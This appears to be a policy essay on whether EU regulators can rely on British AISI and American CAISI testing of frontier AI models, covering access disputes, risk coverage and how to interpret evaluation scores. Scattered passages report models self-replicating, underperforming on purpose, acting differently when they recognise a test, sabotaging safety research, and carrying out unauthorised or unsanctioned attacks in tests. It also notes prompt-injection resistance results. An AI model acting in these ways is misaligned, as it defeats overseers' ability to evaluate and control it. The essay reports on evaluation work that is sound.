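There is little evidence that Anthropic was annoyed with AISI over the embarrassing report on Mythos 5's behaviour that the institute had published four weeks earlier. On 23 October the company released a detailed study of the same incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report from AISI. Anthropic is unlikely to have coordinated a publication with the institute if it wanted to punish it.

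OpenAI, meanwhile, continued to give AISI access. The Cabinet Office told IT Pro in September that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra "only last week", before its public release. AISI's account of that work, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), confirms the timing and adds that OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off. OpenAI gave this access within days of another leading American developer leaving AISI out.

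On 22 September Trump met Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, at the United Nations in New York. The same day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The models affected included the three launched that week, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

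A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The first, also reported in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This makes some sense, because officials may want to fix flaws in government software before more people have a tool that can find them.

The unauthorised actions during AISI's July tests gave Washington a concrete reason to worry about British researchers. American companies had caused similar incidents, so the same worry applies to them. The reason is also weaker now, because Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

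The official's other reason was "because they're American companies". This reason could last much longer than the security argument for keeping a model from Britain, which no longer applies once American agencies have repaired their systems. Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Коммерсантъ's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

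The official also described American review as "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict this, unless American testers had already finished with that model. In that case, Washington would have asked to go first without excluding Britain permanently. But if the American review lasted until launch day, AISI could test only models already on sale. None of the reports mentions a time limit for the review.

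The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration would again let developers give AISI early access. Reuters, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), interpreted the change as a softer line on international AI safety work. It noted that Trump's new AI task force had told developers two days earlier to report security incidents. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters, and the reports do not explain the reversal.

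Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is also the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. If Anthropic was already following the American policy when it released Mythos 5.1, as Politico suggested, the interruption lasted at least 40 days. AISI estimates that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every five months, so it would grow by about a fifth in 40 days.

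### What AISI has tested since

The reversal had a visible effect in November. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. AISI also tested an even newer model, code-named DERWENT, without revealing its developer. The secrecy suggests the model is unreleased, though AISI could have other reasons for it.

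The evidence on OpenAI's November model is less complete. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) reports results for GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled but does not say whether AISI had the model before release. Still, AISI could hardly have obtained that version without OpenAI's help, so OpenAI was at least giving AISI more access than ordinary customers get.

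The test used a new practice network called Zero Energy, the hardest AISI has built. Its designers did not deliberately leave a way in, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both found one in every completed run. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute has so far reported results only for OpenAI models on this network and expects to test other companies' models later. European officials would therefore have to wait to compare OpenAI's best model with Anthropic's on it. The delay may have more to do with AISI's schedule than with politics, since the institute had Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 for other tests.

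In September, before Politico's story, TNW proposed judging whether the Mythos 5.1 decision was an exception by whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before release. The next model, Opus 5.5, reportedly did not, but Mythos 5.2 did two months later. A single launch was therefore not enough to tell whether Europe could count on AISI.

### The letter to Burnham

AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister at the end of November about a different problem with access. Their letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), is mainly about companies using AI to build better AI. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that summarises the letter and adds its own commentary, companies now use the most capable models internally for months before any government tester gets them, and may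 never release some of them.

The letter includes figures from the companies. OpenAI says each of its researchers now directs nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. METR estimates from internal data that models are improving about twice as fast as a result. The blog's summary does not mention the dispute with Washington.

The letter makes even the good outcome look less good for Europe. If the White House never interfered again and AISI tested every model for a month before launch, a company could still have used a model for half a year before the test to write code and design its successor. AISI's findings would help protect European customers, but they would come too late to prevent any harm the model had already done inside the company.

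### Whether a British law would help

AISI needs a developer's consent because no British law gives it a right of access to a model. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote on X that such an institute "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to impose binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The blogger oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for such rules has become much stronger since then.

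If Parliament had required developers to give AISI a new model 30 days before offering it in Britain, Anthropic and OpenAI could have complied with both governments in September by letting the Americans test first and launching later in Britain than elsewhere. AISI would have tested the models, and British customers would have waited a few weeks. A legal duty would also have given the companies a respectable reason to tell the White House that they could not simply agree to its request.

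The law would not have affected Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. Parliament could try to cover models not offered in Britain, but it would struggle to enforce such a rule against a developer in San Francisco. It would have more influence over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. If Washington turned its request into an export ban, an American company would almost certainly obey the ban and keep the model out of Britain.

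A compulsory British test would also cause political problems. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow louder. An American government that dislikes foreign rules might treat the test as another one. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, has already blamed Britain's loss of early access on its regulation of online speech, which has nothing to do with testing models. Other disputes between the two countries could affect AISI in the same way.

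Burnham's government does not seem to be in a hurry to pass an AI law. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). In October his government was preparing to press for tougher security measures and international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). A letter published by UK Parliament after the Hugging Face break-in had asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether they were considering a statute. On 30 November Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

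Even a good British law might not help the AI Office much. A statute that forces companies to hand over secrets usually restricts what officials may do with them, so AISI could gain better access but have less freedom to share. A European government that wanted to benefit would need to ask for a clause letting AISI pass its findings to foreign regulators. Ministers could add it much more easily while drafting the bill than afterwards.

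### Depending on Washington at one remove

Granados Hernández recommended London partly because other governments do not want to depend on American assessments. The events of the autumn weaken that argument. If the AI Office relies on AISI, AISI must still get the model from an American company, which may first need approval from the White House. European officials have no say in either step and may not even know if one has been blocked.

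Washington can influence which new models Britain sees early, but it cannot take back what AISI already has. AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's story, so the interruption did not stop it from reporting on a model it had already tested. Its practice networks, software and experienced staff would remain in London, and the AI Office could learn from them through joint exercises even in a year when no American company shared anything. AISI could also keep testing open-weight models.

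Relying on CAISI directly would involve fewer intermediaries but would be no safer. American agencies now get access to new models first, so CAISI is less likely to lose access. But CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so the AI Office would depend on the US government both to run the tests and to let it read the results.

Keegan McBride predicted that AISI's access would not last. He thinks American officials increasingly treat their country's lead in AI as a security asset, so they could see a British-led network of safety institutes that need early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

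If he is right, European reliance could itself put the access at risk. If AISI found a flaw in a model before release and passed the details to Brussels, and the Commission used them to fine the developer, American officials who already suspected foreign interference would have an example to cite. The next request to withhold a model might then last longer than 40 days. The AI Office could reduce this risk by using British results mainly to decide what to ask or test, and basing any penalty on evidence obtained under its own powers.

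### A mended quarrel or a standing threat

The autumn dispute may have been brief and soon settled. The White House dropped its request within weeks of the story breaking. AISI then got a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, an important model from the company that had earlier left AISI out. Washington also has selfish reasons to keep AISI supplied with models. The British institute has more capacity than CAISI, finds flaws that American companies then fix, and helps to assess Chinese models. An administration worried about the security of its own systems should want that help.

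Others will see the interruption as proof that the US government can withdraw access whenever it likes. As far as the public record shows, it did so through a request from one White House office, without a new law or a formal order, and Anthropic appears to have complied. No published agreement prevents the administration from making the same request again, and the Accord signed during the interruption did not settle whether it could. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire AISI, conclude that it can no longer assume it will keep its privileged access.

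The first reading is probably the better guide to an ordinary month, in which AISI will get most new models. The second describes what the White House is able to do, though the record is too short to predict how often it will do it. Since the start of September, AISI is known to have tested at least two important American models before release and to have missed one, and it reportedly missed three more. The policy changed at least once over the course of those six launches.

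The gaps are unlikely to be random, however. If the White House holds back models to secure American systems first, it will hold back those that are best at hacking, and soonest after a sudden jump in ability. European officials would most want a British report on those models. AISI could therefore supply results for nine launches out of ten and still miss the one that mattered most, so its average record is a poor guide to how useful it would be in a crisis.

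This is less of a problem if the AI Office treats foreign results as warnings, because it loses one source of information and can still question the provider. It is a serious problem if the Office has given up its own cyber testing because it expected to receive AISI's results. For a model on sale in Europe, the Office could use its legal power to demand access, if it had kept staff who could run the test. For a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations, the Office would have no British report and no product on the European market to examine.

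## Whether British and American tests cover the risks European law names

Even if AISI never lost access to another American model, the AI Office would learn only about the risks AISI had chosen to test. Britain selected those risks for its own reasons, as the United States did for CAISI, and neither list matches the one in European law.

### Four risks for every model and a longer list to consider

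Providers that sign the Code of Practice must always assess four "specified" systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the definitions, which come to roughly this:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks arise when a model helps someone cause an attack or accident, for example by making a weapon much easier to develop.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
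- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Providers must also look for other ways a model could endanger public health, safety or security, violate fundamental rights, or harm society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material, damage to public mental health, and threats to democratic processes, the environment and "non-human welfare".

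A provider has to consider the examples on the longer list, but it needs to analyse a risk in full only if the risk is systemic, meaning that it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. For example, a chatbot that gives biased career advice does harm, but its provider could argue that the risk isn't systemic because much weaker models do the same. The experts who chaired the drafting favoured this narrow reading and asked the Commission to confirm it.

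When a provider decides how much risk to accept, the Code also requires it to define measurable tiers for the four specified risks, based on what the model can do. For other risks, the provider may use different criteria if such tiers are unsuitable. AISI and CAISI mostly measure what models can do, so their results are much easier to use for the four specified risks.

### AISI after its change of name

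When the British government replaced "safety" with "security" in AISI's name in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* links the new name to a focus on serious risks with security implications. The Code's examples include non-discrimination and freedom of expression, so the government ruled out two European concerns as priorities.

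Three months later, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* listed six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could serve a weapons programme as well as medicine), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. AISI chooses risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and it may change the list. In its work on crime, AISI looks for ways AI could harm "UK citizens".

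Each of the Code's four specified risks has a rough counterpart on this list. AISI has published most about hacking, but it has also worked a lot on loss of control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that success rates on tests of whether models can copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models could also deliberately underperform when told to, though AISI had found no evidence of them doing either spontaneously. In November 2025 AISI published tests for misalignment in three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and this April it reported on whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research.

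AISI's work on biology is harder to judge from outside, because its agenda leaves out the details of dual-use science. Two studies from October 2026 give some idea of it. In one, AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If they could, that would weaken controls on who may use the originals. The other found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well, but that further training might undo the protection. Officials in Brussels cannot learn from either study how much a new general-purpose model would help someone make a weapon.

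AISI's remit is wider than its name suggests, as its study of political persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, shows. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and the researchers used 19 models to argue about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue did so by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

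These results suggest that providers should worry less about personalised targeting, which the Code's definition of harmful manipulation mentions twice, and more about what someone could do by retraining a model. But the participants had agreed to join a study, whereas the Code emphasises people who do not notice that anyone is influencing them. The models were also at least a year older than those now on sale. AISI can publish a hacking test within days of a launch, but a study of this size takes months.

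AISI has also studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how the phrasing of a question encourages a model to flatter the user, and how much AI raises productivity at work. Its Societal Resilience Team was set up in response to problems such as chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm. This work covers parts of the Code's longer list, including public mental health and democratic processes. But most of it consists of separate research projects, which AISI does not appear to repeat on each new model.

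### CAISI and the Chinese models

CAISI's mandate is narrower and more openly national. When the Commerce Department renamed CAISI in June 2025, it told the center to concentrate on risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. July's AI Action Plan asked CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general guide to managing AI risks.

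CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, followed these priorities. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption, and found DeepSeek's behind on all four. CAISI warned that the DeepSeek models' security weaknesses and censorship might endanger developers, consumers and American national security. A European regulator might share the concern about security, but it has no reason to care whether American models are more widely adopted than Chinese ones.

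NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covered hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally in an overall score and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months. On difficult hacking puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%. The two models were much closer on a set of advanced science questions, scoring 90% and 96%.

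CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered five subjects, and only hacking is directly a risk on the European list. CAISI was measuring how far China is behind the United States, and for that purpose mathematics matters as much as hacking. To decide whether the model was dangerous, the AI Office would also need to know how well the model's safeguards worked, whether it could escape human control and how persuasive it was, none of which the evaluation covered.

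American interests shaped the choice of subjects, but I see no sign that they distorted the scores. CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, used some tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up.

A bigger limitation for the AI Office is that CAISI's recent public assessments of individual models cover Chinese models. Most of the models the Office supervises are American, and these assessments include American models mainly for comparison. CAISI also tests unreleased American models, but the Office cannot count on seeing the results.

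DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISI, is more useful to Europeans. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject. The test has 600 questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. A typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dangerous.

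That is a warning about safeguards in models that Europeans may be using. But a correct answer does not show that a beginner could do the work in a laboratory. Researchers call the extra help a person gets from a model "uplift". CAISI is still working out how to measure it and asked for comments on a draft guide in November, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

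Hacking remains the American government's main public concern. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the voluntary testing framework the White House finalised in August is about models' hacking abilities. Five weeks later, the White House had still not published the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so Europeans could not check what else it covered.

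### The European list against the published tests

The table covers tests and related research that AISI and CAISI published in 2025 and 2026. Both institutes also do work they don't publish, so one of them may already have tested what the last column lists as missing.

| Risk in the Code | AISI | CAISI | Main gaps in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Coding agents that rebuild biological tools; open-weight protein models | DualChem, on about 30 frontier models | Radiological and nuclear risks; weapons uplift from named new models |
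| Cyber offence | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and leading Chinese models | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 | Systems that European operators actually run |
| Loss of control | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5; GPT-6 Astra | No separate test | Models that companies use only internally |
| Harmful manipulation | 19 models in the *Science* study | Censorship in DeepSeek's models | The newest models; covert campaigns; most EU languages |
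| Public health | Research on flattery by chatbots | None | Effects on users' mental health over time |
| Fundamental rights | Work on preventing child sexual abuse material | None | Discrimination and privacy |
| Society as a whole | Chatbots and voters; productivity at work | None | Elections outside Britain; concentration of power |

### Languages, infrastructure and effects after release

The EU has 24 official languages. Scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre want tests to reflect that diversity, and a model that does well in English may struggle in another language, according to Pulse-Z. RealityTest probably has the widest language coverage of AISI's recent public work. It checks in five languages whether an AI system discloses that it is an AI when a user asks.

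The language of a test hardly matters for hacking, because the same web browser flaw can be exploited in Lisbon and London, but it matters a great deal for manipulation. Someone who wanted to influence an election in Slovakia would use a model in Slovak, and AISI has little reason to spend British money on measuring how persuasive the model would be in that language. Safeguards may also work less well in some languages than in others, so testing a model's filters in English gives less assurance about how well they work in Slovak.

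The lack of tests specific to European infrastructure is a less serious gap. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path through it. The model got all the way through in one of ten attempts. From this they concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a foothold. This conclusion applies equally to such networks in the EU.

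The test provides little evidence about whether the model could stop French trains. That is for the operators and ENISA to assess, as is the safety of banks' own software. The AI Office could still rely on AISI's assessment of the model's general hacking ability.

Some harms appear only after release, when millions of people use a model in ways that nobody tested. For example, a model might gradually make lonely users more isolated, even if each answer looked harmless by itself. AISI has analysed 177,000 software tools for AI agents to learn what people use agents for, but companies hold most of the data about users' conversations.

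The Code gives Europeans a way to study these harms without AISI or CAISI. It requires signatories to monitor their models after release and to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale. Signatories must also give evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code's exemption for comparably safe models applies here too. A company normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. A university in Warsaw could therefore test how a model treats Polish users if it met the company's published criteria and had the money.

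### Where the overlap is enough

Supporters of reliance can fairly argue that the overlap is largest for the risks that threaten the most lives. A biological attack could kill more people than any other misuse on the list, and AISI has worked on chemical and biological risks since its early days. Its hacking tests are thorough, frequent and mostly public. Governments are beginning to agree on cyber risks, while broader risks remain poorly mapped, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*. On this view, the AI Office should first use the existing tests for the gravest dangers and address the other risks later.

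The case for relying on British and American tests is strong for hacking, but weaker for biology because so many of the results are secret. The tests also cover loss of control well, but almost all of that coverage comes from Britain's AISI, so European regulators would have little to replace it with in a year without British access.

Advocates of European testing can rightly reply that the gaps are largest where European law is most distinctive, in fundamental rights, democracy and public health. But those gaps may matter less for enforcement than the table suggests, because many of these risks will not count as systemic for a particular model, and other EU laws already cover some of them. EU data protection law deals with privacy, for example, and the Digital Services Act deals with illegal content on large platforms.

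Manipulation is the most serious gap because it is one of the four specified risks, so a provider cannot claim that it isn't systemic. The only large British study uses older models and British participants, and CAISI has been interested mainly in Chinese censorship. British support for this work may also end, and the AI Office would have no say in that decision. The government dropped bias and free speech from the institute's focus with a single announcement, and it could drop human influence the same way, especially if American officials complained that such research was a pretext for censorship.

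If the Office relied on AISI's tests for hacking, it could spend more of its own effort on testing for manipulation. It should also ask AISI which risks it has tested each model for.

### What the AI Office has commissioned

The AI Office has already begun to buy its own tests. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million in six lots. Four lots match the Code's specified risks, and a fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use a technology. In a tender notice titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asks contractors to model each risk, propose thresholds, adapt existing tests and write new ones that stay private to the Commission.

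FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the work on CBRN risks. Its partners include SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks from AI. Over three years they will build tests, look for ways around safeguards and brief the Commission on new models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026).

Part of this work deliberately repeats what exists. SecureBio had already won a contract to build biological tests for CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). It will now supply the AI Office with established tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and write others for threats that current tests miss. Chris Canal, who runs Equistamp, another member of the consortium, told Axios about working with both the EU and British governments on their approaches.

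Using the same specialists saves money and makes results easier to compare. It also means that if SecureBio overlooks a way in which a model could help make a pathogen, the US government and the Commission may both overlook it. Private questions give the Commission new information even on subjects that have already been tested, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. They can train it on widely used tests, knowingly or not, and its score then overstates its ability.

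The contracts on manipulation and sociotechnical risks are more likely to fill gaps. FAR.AI will help with the first by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. The consultancy Technopolis Group has a role in the second, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). The AI Office has shown an interest in the neglected subjects before. Its list of risks for an earlier expert workshop included discrimination, privacy and disinformation, according to BABL AI's *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks*. The contractors do not appear to have published any results yet, so it is too early to tell how much of the longer list they will cover.

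The whole tender is worth about €3 million a year over three years, roughly one twenty-fifth of AISI's annual spending. The lot for manipulation was worth about €1.2 million, compared with €2 million for cyber offence, the risk that AISI already tests most. If each participant cost €3, a study as large as the one in *Science* would cost about €230,000 in one language and €5.5 million in all 24. The contractors could use far fewer participants, but they would probably still have to limit testing to a handful of languages.

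## Whether a foreign test result can be checked and reused

Even when AISI has tested a model for the right risk, the AI Office still has to interpret the score. Two competent teams can get very different scores from the same model, and so can one team that tests it twice. An official who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the model lacks the capability or the test failed to detect it.

### Why one model gets several scores

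A test result depends heavily on how much computing the evaluators allow. They usually set the limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and end the attempt when the model has used them up. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares scores under different limits. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a human expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take an expert about 14 hours.

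The limit also changes how fast the models seem to be improving. AISI's estimate that task length doubles every five months comes from tests with the smaller limit. For models released over the past year, the larger limit makes the trend about 60% steeper. But extra computing did not help on a set of healthcare questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI finds that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

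Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. One evaluator could truthfully report that the model solved the task, and another that it usually failed. The first report is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the second to one who gets a single chance.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network's July guidance, covers many other settings, including the wording of the instructions, the model's reasoning effort, and the "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. Evaluators should also record whether safeguards were on and which company hosted the model. Hosts may compress a model or limit how much text it can take in, so the same model can have materially different abilities on different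 hosts. European testers who run an open-weight model on their own machines could accidentally weaken it in the same way. The guidance advises them to check first that their results roughly match published ones.

### When a model fails a test

If a model breaks into a practice network, that is proof that it can, provided it did not cheat. Evaluators must rule out cheating, but they can usually do so by reading the record of the run. A failure has many more possible explanations.

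A capable model can fail a test through bad luck. If a model fails all ten attempts, its long-run success rate could still be as high as 31%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result). A low token limit can also cause a capable model to fail. No model that AISI tested completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that none of them could complete it.

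The test may also be broken. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking puzzle whose instructions mentioned a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py". That mistake caused four failures in ten attempts. In another puzzle, two models failed every time, probably because the test environment could not download a file that anyone could open in an ordinary browser. Signs of such faults appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's.

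The model may also have refused the task, or done badly on purpose. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized one, but NAAIMES warns that a model may do so without mentioning it.

A model's failure becomes better evidence that it lacks a capability as evaluators rule out these explanations. They can turn off the safeguards, show that a person or another model can solve the task in the same environment, and raise the token limit until the score stops improving. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for the token limit. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

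### Three successes in ten

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 show how much a regulator can learn from a published result. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which a model has to find a weakness in a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model had completed before April 2025. AISI averaged the results over five runs of up to 50 million tokens.

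The other main test was the 32-step attack, which begins with scouting the network and ends with full control of it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and it did so in three of ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 65%, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be as low as one in ten or as high as six in ten. AISI would have needed around 80 attempts to estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points. Even then, the interval would account only for chance, not for the effect of different tools or a different version of the model.

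The 73% is harder to interpret because AISI's account does not give the number of expert challenges. If the model solved 11 of 15, the interval would run from about 45% to 92%; if it solved 73 of 100, from about 63% to 81%. Repeating each challenge five times doesn't make up for having few challenges, because the AI Office would want to know how the model does on other similar ones.

The AI Office could conclude from the 32-step attack that this version of Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself, once somebody had directed it to and given it access. A single genuine success would be enough to show this. As with Kimi K3, the result did not show that the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The Office also could not treat 30% as the most an attacker could achieve, because the model was still improving as it approached the 100-million-token limit,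 and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

In the April tests, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

Results published in May supported that caution. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a later saved version of the same model, completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the 32-step attack in six. If an official had written in April that Mythos Preview could not attack industrial systems, the claim would have been false within weeks for a model with the same name.

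The rise from three successes to six could be chance, since two identical versions would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. But the new success on Cooling Tower makes it much more likely that the model improved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a much stronger April version, which went to the members of Project Glasswing. If AISI's first results came from the early checkpoint, they understated the capabilities of the model those companies had.

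In its April account, AISI did not identify the checkpoint, say whether safeguards were on, or describe the software that connected the model to its tools. The AI Office would need all of this to judge whether the result applied to a product on sale in Europe. It would also need the records of the seven failed runs to see where each one stopped. If they all stopped at the same step, a small improvement in the model could raise the success rate sharply; otherwise, progress would probably be more gradual.

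### What the joint exercises found

The AI Office has practised this kind of analysis with other members of the network. The first two joint exercises took place in San Francisco in November 2024 and Paris in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The second, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

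The third exercise, published in July 2025, was about agents. Nine of the network's ten members took part. The United States is not listed among them, although the evaluators used CAISI's version of one set of puzzles.

The AI Office, AISI and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests on two open-weight models, labelled E and F. They used 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench collection and 79 from the Intercode collection. Each model had ten attempts at every puzzle. After a first round with standard settings, they changed one setting at a time.

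The choice of puzzles mattered far more than any setting. Model E succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on Intercode but only about a tenth on Cybench. Results also often differed between attempts at the same puzzle. On Intercode, Model E had both successes and failures on 39 of the 79 puzzles, and Model F did on 45. A tester who gave each model only one attempt could have ended up with quite a different list of solved puzzles. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts, but five more did little to reduce it further.

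When the evaluators removed one of the models' tools, the models usually worked around the loss but used far more tokens. Raising the temperature worsened one model's performance and hardly affected the other's. Seah and colleagues name Model F as the sensitive one in their closing summary, but their detailed figures show it was Model E, so a regulator who had only the summary would have adjusted the wrong model.

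Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference to either model's performance. In later tests, AISI found large gains from much higher limits, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. The AI Office therefore can't copy its settings from an old exercise, even one it helped to run.

Singapore led the other half of the third exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of private information. Two more models, A and B, attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Of these, only English and French are official EU languages. Depending on the language, Model A handled 33% to 57% of the tasks safely, and Model B 14% to 35%. The models handled slightly more tasks safely in English overall, but not for every model or type of task. The evaluators ran each task only once and had trouble translating the tools consistently, so small differences between languages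 mean little.

The Canadian team's work on Farsi shows how such scores can mislead. When an attacker hid malicious instructions in material the agent was reading, the models resisted them better in Farsi than in English. The team suspected the models were just worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A good safety score in Estonian or Maltese might have the same explanation.

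The exercise also compared human graders with two AI models that graded the same runs. The models disagreed with the humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and were usually more lenient. If AISI used an AI grader for a test, the AI Office would need to know how often people had checked its grades.

These exercises tested evaluation methods rather than ranking current models. The members withheld the models' names, and the models are now well over a year old. AISI does not mention a fourth exercise in its account of the network's July 2026 meeting. The guidance completed for that meeting mainly covers automatically graded tests of model capabilities. It leaves out tests of agents, as well as attacks on safeguards and studies of uplift, whose results are among those the AI Office would most want to reuse.

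### Shared software and private tasks

Evaluators can compare results more easily if they use the same software. Inspect, AISI's open-source framework, gives a model tasks and tools and logs what happens. In the third exercise, AISI suggested code to convert the models' output into Inspect's standard categories, such as messages and tool calls. A European team that knows Inspect could read AISI's logs, check the grading and rerun public tests without writing new software. Singapore's Moonshot is a similar tool.

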